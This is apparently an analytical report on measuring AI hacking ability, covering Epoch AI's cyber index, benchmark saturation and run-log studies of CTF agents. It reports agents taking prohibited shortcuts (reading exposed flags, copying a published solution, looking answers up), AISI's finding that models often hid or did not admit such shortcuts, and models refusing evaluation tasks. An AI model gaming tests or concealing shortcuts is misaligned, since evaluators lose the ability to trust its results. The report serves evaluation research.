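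Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope reflects how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a slightly more capable model solves many more of them, and the score rises steeply. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is sensitive, but only over a narrow range of ability, while a test with a wider spread of difficulty covers more models and measures each one less precisely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two general benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model must gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on the steeper one, and about 35 on the other.

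A computer estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. Cybench was the only hacking benchmark among the 38.

Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them.

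### Mythos Preview, seven months ahead

For the June index, Epoch AI collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks and drew a straight trend line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so its ability in April 2026 was what the trend would have reached around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

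The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months. If the two errors were independent, it would be barely plausible that the true gap between the models is zero rather than four months. But an error in the trend line would shift both models' estimates in the same direction, so their order is probably more certain than the overlap suggests.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench. In SCONE-Bench, an Anthropic test, models attack 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that were exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI entered a score of 100% for Mythos Preview because Anthropic said the model had exploited every vulnerability tested.

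*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, disputes that there was any jump, arguing that the newest models are in line with long-term trends. Its evidence is SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark on which the best models rose from about 60% at the start of 2025 to about 80% a year later. Researchers had forecast 87%, and Mythos Preview's 93% was only slightly above the projection.

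A ceiling effect weakens the argument. Mythos Preview gained 13 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified in a few months, compared with 20 over the previous year, but its gain was larger in log-odds (1.2 compared with 1.0). SWE-bench Verified is also weak evidence about hacking in either direction, because it measures the repair of ordinary software bugs.

It is harder to tell whether one model above the line means faster progress from then on. Ho and colleagues simulated models and benchmarks to test how well a linked index detects accelerations. When ability began to grow twice as fast, their procedure usually detected the change within two to three months. When nothing had accelerated, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations on average. They recommend using the procedure only as a prompt for further investigation.

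### Why GPT-5.5 had looked equal

In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 (another AISI count also has 3 for GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 had done better than Mythos Preview on a range of CTF tasks. The comparison mattered for policy because Anthropic had expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a comparable model, and defenders were counting on that time.

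Those results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. On April 7, Anthropic gave a stronger version to its partners in Project Glasswing, a program for securing widely used software. This version is the newer checkpoint in AISI's tests. Epoch AI calls the two versions "early" and "April", which is confusing because AISI published its results for the early version in April and for the April version in May. On the index, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were right about the version they had seen tested.

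Other comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The table shows their published scores on four benchmarks, one of which is essentially saturated.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 83.1% | 0.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | About 25% | 29.2% | 0.2 |
| ExploitGym | 13.4% | 17.5% | 0.3 |
| ExploitBench | 34% | 62% | 1.1 |

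Saturation explains the small gap on CyberGym but not those on CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym, where both models scored well below the maximum. The benchmarks' slopes may explain part of the difference. Under Epoch's formula, the gap in ability is the gap in log-odds divided by the slope, so a log-odds gap of 1.1 on a steep benchmark and one of 0.3 on a shallow benchmark could reflect the same lead. Mythos Preview may also have been especially good at attacking V8, the browser component that all of ExploitBench's tasks involve, but four pairs of scores are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

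### Private tests and mixed rules

Linking two benchmarks depends on models that were tested on both, and hacking benchmarks share few models. Scores on OpenAI's simulated networks are available only for OpenAI's models. The security company XBOW reported results for six models on a private web-hacking test, but Epoch AI could not confirm any details of the set-up. The index has to estimate both the difficulty and the slope of XBOW's test from those six scores, which is possible only if the same six models are well measured on other benchmarks.

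The selection of scores may also be biased. Epoch AI accepts that developers can choose flattering results for their reports, but argues that its general index also includes tests it runs itself and independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. This argument is weaker for the June cyber index because none of its scores came from Epoch's own test runs. The index used independent results, such as AISI's, but many scores came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports.

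The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts. Most scores are pass@1, but the index uses pass@8 for SCONE-Bench, pass@12 for OpenAI's CTF challenges and pass@16 for OpenAI's simulated networks. The fit can partly account for this, because giving every model 12 attempts makes the test easier for all of them, which can be recorded as a lower difficulty. With equally hard tasks and independent attempts, 12 attempts raise a success rate of 1% to 11%, 5% to 46% and 20% to 93%. In log-odds, those are increases of 2.5, 2.8 and 4.0. The increase is nearly constant for weak models but grows for stronger ones, so scores on a pass@12 test approach the ceiling more abruptly than a curve with a single slope can fit.

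Changing the rules within one benchmark is worse, because a change in set-up then shows up in the fit as a change in ability. Epoch AI avoided this for OpenAI's CTF challenges by treating the original and revised sets as two benchmarks. For AISI's simulated networks, it used only runs with 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, whose progress had clearly stopped well before its limit of 10 million. For each ExploitBench task, it took the better of each model's results with and without nudges. Taking the better of two noisy results raises scores somewhat, especially for models whose results vary most.

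Token budgets still differ between benchmarks. A model that uses a long budget unusually well would therefore look stronger on AISI's networks than on tests capped at two million tokens, and a single ability value has to average the two.

The estimated maxima for CyberGym and ExploitGym are another source of error. Epoch AI left out Anthropic's newest results on writing exploits, partly because nobody knew the highest possible score. Saturated tests do less harm because Epoch's fit minimizes squared errors in the scores themselves, rather than in their log-odds, which would be infinite for a perfect score. A model that scores 100% where the formula predicts 98% adds a squared error of only 0.0004, compared with 0.0225 for a 15-point miss, so a perfect score hardly changes the estimate.

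Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, even though the underlying answers are the same. The cyber index includes each of AISI's four difficulty tiers as a separate benchmark. Epoch AI prepared ExploitBench's data so that each of the 41 vulnerabilities could enter separately, but decided against it. Entering them separately would have greatly increased the weight of the test on which Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was widest.

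The published intervals capture only some of this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, in the current version of the index, they come largely from repeatedly drawing random samples of each model's benchmark results and refitting its ability. This shows how much a model's position depends on which tests it took, but it doesn't correct for a wrong maximum or an unusual token budget, which stays in the data every time that test is drawn.

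### New tests and new models in the same season

ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in May 2026, just as a model became able to do well on them. This timing makes the newest part of the scale the least reliable. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat.

If the fit overestimates a new test's difficulty, it also overestimates the ability of the first model to succeed on it. In the invented example, suppose the fit puts the new test's difficulty at 5 when it is really 4. The later model's score of 50% then gives it an ability of 5 instead of 4. The old, saturated test can hardly reveal this error, because a model of ability 5 should score 99.3% on it and a model of ability 4 should score 98.2%. That difference is smaller than the standard error, which is about 2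 points with 40 tasks.

ExploitGym is more exposed to this problem than ExploitBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 solved fewer than 2% of ExploitGym's tasks, while ExploitBench's partial credit gave even weaker models scores above zero. Each later model that scores in the middle of the curve improves the estimate of the benchmark's difficulty. Because Epoch AI refits everything jointly, a model's value can shift slightly even when its own scores have not changed.

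### One number for several skills

The formula gives each AI model a single ability score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that statistical models of this kind require careful validation that one underlying ability mainly drives the answers. Ho and colleagues admit that this assumption is false but defend it as a simple approximation. On general benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on average. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on a test of recognizing places from images.

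Hacking benchmarks may fit less well because they test different skills. The June index includes Microsoft's CTI-REALM, in which models write rules for detecting attacks, and NL2Bash, in which they turn plain English into shell commands. GLM-5.2 kept up with stronger models on AISI's separate tasks than it did on AISI's simulated networks, so an index has to put it at a level in between that matches neither result.

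A combined index hides the weaknesses of hacking agents in the same way. For example, the lack of progress on Irregular's evasion tasks would appear only as a poor fit between predicted and observed scores.

### Later versions of the index

Epoch AI has since expanded its cyber index. It now fits 34 cyber benchmarks together with the general ones, then holds the difficulties and slopes fixed while it recalculates each model's ability from its hacking scores alone. The general benchmarks supply many of the shared models that hacking benchmarks lack, but linking the benchmarks this way also relies on the assumption that hacking and general ability rise and fall together. A model needs scores on only two cyber benchmarks to receive a value, whereas the general index requires four.

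Epoch AI warns against reading long-term trends from indexes like this one. It scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the cyber index would rise at that pace even if hacking ability were growing twice as fast as other abilities. The cyber index can still show a one-off jump, such as Mythos Preview's, or a group of models falling behind.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. GLM-5.3, the highest-ranked open-weight model, scored the same as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively.

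Epoch AI switched its general index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The new method gives a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope, and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The cyber index still starts from the earlier method.

### No test with room left for finding vulnerabilities

Most of the benchmarks in the June index measure exploit development, in which a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find the flaw. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so its estimate of a seven-month lead provides little evidence about this skill.

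It looked instead at public records of newly reported vulnerabilities. For 21 notable software makers and projects, the number of reports rated High or Critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with up to $100 million in free use of the model under Project Glasswing. Using an older model to search far more might have produced much of the same increase.

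Reports from individual projects are mixed. Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools, which had already scanned curl, were very good at finding flaws. The result also has a floor effect, because if curl had almost no findable flaws left, a much better model would have found just as few.

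The closest thing to a discovery benchmark was Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test, in which models must find flaws in programs and then exploit them. The lowest level of success is a crash, which Mythos 5 caused in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Those scores suggest Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.8 at discovery too, though causing a crash also requires building the right input.

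FrontierCyber, first released in the same month as the index, includes products with no known flaws. Irregular says GPT-6 Astra consistently finds and exploits serious vulnerabilities, but a failed task can mean either that the model found nothing or that it couldn't exploit what it found. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, now publishes separate scores for discovering vulnerabilities in real software and for how far a model gets through an intrusion.

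## What run logs show that success rates hide

Epoch AI's index, like the benchmarks it combines, starts from final scores. A run log records every command the agent issued, the output it received and usually the reasoning it wrote in between. Suppose two agents have each solved 40 of 40 tasks, so their scores can't rank them. If each run included 20 failed commands, each agent's logs contain 800 occasions when it had to notice a failure and try something else. An evaluator can count how many steps the agent took to do so and how often it repeated itself instead. These counts measure recovery directly, whereas a success rate mixes it with technical skill, luck and the budget. The 800 occasions aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than 800 separate tests, but they are still informative after the score reaches its ceiling.

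In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that only logs can show whether a score is too high because of shortcuts or too low because of faulty tools or refusals. Both errors appear in recent studies of hacking agents.

### Flags without an attack

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, Cybench and a small suite, CTFTiny. A run that cost more than $3 counted as a failure. Two judge models labeled each step with its stage in the attack. The researchers then checked where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had exploited the target before that. Some counts in the table are calculated from the paper's published totals.

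| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read an exposed flag without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked it up online | 8 | 0.8% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The researchers had no reference solutions, so the first row includes any real attack, and the share of flags won by the intended route may be lower than 73%. The second row is also legitimate, because an agent that breaks a cipher in its written reasoning has still broken it. For the remaining flags, about 16%, there is no evidence of the skill being tested.

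Recall appears rare, but nine flags is a lower bound. Like Palisade's contamination check, the count misses models that remember a method and then carry it out. It could also miss a model that remembers a flag and writes a plausible derivation for it. Other tests suggest a larger effect. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% in live competitions, although the live tasks may have been harder. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave models the questions from a public defensive competition without any tools or data. Three leading models still earned about half the points, perhaps partly by guessing. The paper did not run this check on its hacking tasks.

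The share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. The Cybench figure may reflect this set-up more than the benchmark. The median model recovered only 36% of the Cybench flags, while five of the same six models scored between 44% and 94% in Kassianik and colleagues' tests. In one Cybench run, the agent had no chance to attack because it could not reach the target server, and it took the flag from the organizers' published solution.

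These logs are better evidence of whether an attack took place than of planning or recovery. Agents spent 52% of their steps on reconnaissance and less than 2% on anything after the break-in, the stage at which a long attack would need a plan. All six models belong to one generation, so the study cannot show a trend over time. The share of flags backed by an attack can also saturate at 100%, and evaluators could raise it by repairing the tasks, even if the models stayed the same.

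### How shortcuts bring the ceiling forward

The flag was exposed in Milner and colleagues' runs of Robust CBC, the hardest task in Cybench. All six models recovered it and none carried out the intended attack, so solving the task in that set-up was no evidence of better cryptographic reasoning.

If the ten hardest tasks in a suite of 40 expose their flags in this way, a model that can properly solve only the other 30 will score 100%, and evaluators will call the suite saturated. Its valid score is 75%, so there were still ten hard tasks left to measure progress with. A later model that can properly solve all 40 will get the same score. If the ten easiest tasks exposed their flags instead, strong models' scores would hardly change. The damage therefore depends on which tasks have shortcuts as well as how many.

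Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered every model's score by about 17 to 23 percentage points. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. On the Hack The Box tasks, the correlation was close to zero. Some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, because a few flags can reorder six models of similar ability.

Evaluators can't solve the problem just by deleting bad tasks. Only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models. A third of the challenges that any model solved had both valid and invalid solutions, even with derivations counted as valid. A keyword search of the command that produced the flag didn't help either, because it marked 28% of the attack-backed flags as suspicious and 29% of the unsupported ones.

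Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched older logs in 2025 and found that agents reached the solution by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and 4.8% of runs on an internal version of CVE-Bench. The Cybench figure covers agents that looked up answers, so it is not comparable to Milner and colleagues' 31%, which consists mostly of exposed flags. The closest comparison in Milner and colleagues' data is the 17 flags that agents recalled or looked up, about 1.2% of all runs.

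AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in AISI's cyber tests. How often a model did this was not clearly related to its capability. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and it is not aware of any published result inflated by a successful shortcut.

### Progress that stops after twenty steps

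For runs that end without a flag, the log can show where and how the agent got stuck. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave each model three runs of up to 60 steps on every machine, with partial credit for checkpoints. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, many repeated failing commands or started over, and they often redid work because they had not saved the results. Some gained access as an ordinary user and then searched for the flag without first trying to get the administrator rights they needed to read it.

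These are failures of planning and recovery, rarely of basic tool use. The study can't show whether newer models fail less in these ways, because it compared only affordable models at one point in time. Its checkpoint score will saturate at the same time as the final-flag success rate, and the researchers have 20 harder machines in reserve for when that happens. They could also track how much progress an agent makes after step 20. This would distinguish persistent agents from those that only start well, until agents finish every machine within 20 steps.

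An agent can complete more stages of a task without being better at it. *Reveree* (2026) followed agents through the stages of reverse engineering. On tasks from NYU CTF Bench, 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed runs reached the stage of identifying the program's algorithm. On easier picoCTF tasks, 95% of failed runs reached that stage, a higher share than among successful runs, probably because capable agents found the flag without a full analysis. A model that got better at finding flags this way would complete fewer stages and appear to get worse.

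The same study sorted 852 failed runs by how they ended. Half ran out of budget and a quarter ended because the agent gave up. OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, whereas Claude Opus ran out of budget in 85% of its failures. All of these runs score zero. A larger budget might help some of the runs that ran out succeed, but it would do little for an agent that gives up before using the budget it has.

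### Wrong leads among forty targets

In an ordinary CTF task, the target is known to have a flaw, so it usually makes sense for an agent to keep trying. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) instead placed 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and let the agents choose among them. For each service, the harness ran a chain of short-lived agents, each passing its findings and failed attempts to the next. After three failures, a critic model could suggest a change of direction.

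Gemini 3 Pro found the most correct flags, 11 of 40, and submitted two wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro found eight and GPT-5.2 found seven, and neither submitted a wrong flag. Gemini's wrong flags, which the success rate leaves out, show that it was also more likely to submit an unproven result.

In a further experiment with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved services took fewer than two agents on average, while abandoned ones took between four and nine. The researchers conclude that struggling agents make more attempts without sufficiently revising their earlier hypotheses. This would be fixation, but the counts are weak evidence for it, because the harness abandons a service only after several agents have failed, so abandoned services use more agents by design.

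The researchers also found that Opus 4.5's agents lasted 7 to 19 rounds each, against 35 to 49 for GPT-5.2's, and read this as fragmented reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.5's agents used up their money sooner. Each agent had a fixed dollar budget, and in the setting with the smallest budgets, a round with Opus 4.5 cost about six times as much as one with GPT-5.2. It is also unclear what counted as "solved", because GPT-5.2 is listed with 22 to 25 solved services in this experiment but seven correct flags in the main one.

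Opus 4.5 solved 15 services when given fewer agents with larger budgets, up from 10, but the difference could be due to chance. Continuing after failed attempts sometimes led to a solve. In one documented chain, five agents failed before the sixth captured the flag with a technique that the critic had suggested to the fifth.

The study offers little evidence of improvement between generations. Opus 4.5 found seven correct flags and the older Claude Sonnet 4 found five, too small a difference to mean much. One of its measures, the share of repeated observations, has almost no room left to improve because it was already between 0% and 4.8% for all six models. This measure counts only observations that agents chose to submit, so an agent could repeat a failing command many times without affecting it. Two additional challenges, which hid an internal service behind a public one, left more room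 for improvement, as no model found more than two of their five flags.

### What a solved task cost

Kassianik and colleagues used logs to measure how success depends on spending. They ran 39 Cybench tasks three times per model, with a limit of $2.10 per run that the agents did not know about. Because the logs record the cost of each model call, they could replay a finished run and mark it as failed if its cost had exceeded a lower limit before the agent got the flag. They could therefore calculate the success rate at any smaller budget from one set of runs.

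| Model | Success at $0.80 | Success at $2.10 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 0.8 |

Measured in points, Opus 4.8 seems to benefit seven times as much from the extra money as GPT-5.5. Measured in log-odds, it benefits about twice as much, and even that comparison is doubtful because GPT-5.5 had no room left to improve. The next table shows why, sorting each model's 117 runs by outcome. Its figures are calculated from the published rates, and those for Opus 4.8 come from a later set of runs.

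| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 |

All of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals, in which either the model declined to help or the provider's filter blocked the reply, so 94% was the highest score it could get under that policy. Sol scored only 9.4% but solved every task it didn't refuse. It scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other conditions may have changed as well. An evaluator who saw only the 9.4% would have concluded that Sol, the newer model, was far worse at hacking. The method for identifying refusals relies partly on phrases of apology or inability, so it could count an agent that gave up as one that refused.

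The logs show differences between models even on solved tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per run and DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145. Most models gained little after about 50 calls, but DeepSeek was still solving new tasks after 800. The researchers suggest that a larger budget on Cybench gives models more chances to recover from false starts. That is plausible, but they did not count false starts, and a long run can also consist of slow, steady work, so the study measures efficiency more directly than recovery.

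It does not show whether newer models recover better, because refusals distort the scores of the newest ones. Its measure would take longer to saturate than a plain success rate, since once every model succeeds within a $2.10 limit, evaluators can lower the limit until the scores spread out again. As with AISI's token cap, this would rank models by efficiency, which may not match their ability on harder tasks.

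### Judges, written reasoning and missing failures

Most log studies use models to read logs that are too long for people. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested this approach by comparing automatic labels with human ones on a sample of runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Human raters reached 0.78 with each other. The best combination of models, in which one summarized the log and another judged the summary, reached 0.72 with the humans. Because the judge receives only the summary, its labels can't account for anything the summary leaves out. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges scored below zero.

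Even an agreement score of 0.72 is modest for comparing models with similar results. If the human and the judge each mark a fifth of the checkpoints as passed, they disagree on about 9% of all checkpoints. Some of these errors cancel out, but the models in second to fifth place were only two points apart.

Security researchers also rechecked 92 of Milner and colleagues' labels, agreeing with 93.5% of the apparent attacks and 86.7% of the exposed flags. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 77 attacks and 15 exposed flags. With so few exposed flags, the second rate could easily be off by ten points or more. If both rates held for the whole study, the share of exposed flags would be about 17% instead of 14%. Judgments made during a run can also be wrong. In the successful chain from *CTFExplorer*, the critic dismissed the last agent's result as a hallucination after the grader had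 already accepted the flag. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to the method, says that much current practice is based on informal experiments.

An agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than its commands. AISI found that models often did not mention a prohibited shortcut in their reasoning and did not reliably admit to it afterward. This matters for studies that infer why an agent failed from what it wrote. Deng and colleagues, for example, classified a failure as a gap in capability if the agent described the right approach and then issued faulty commands. If the description did not match what drove the agent's actions, the failure could be misclassified. Lovelace and colleagues were stricter about progress, crediting a subtask only when the target's output or other direct evidence confirmed it.

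Their study also shows how saturation can affect log analysis. The older agent's stalled runs showed that it failed to act on evidence it already had. The newer agent solved all three main targets, so there were no failed runs on them to check for the same weakness. The researchers also made three exploratory runs on a longer fourth target, but with a different model, Claude Opus 5, so those runs can't settle whether the newer agent still had the weakness. Another way to look for it would be to compare successful runs closely, including the detours the agents recovered from.
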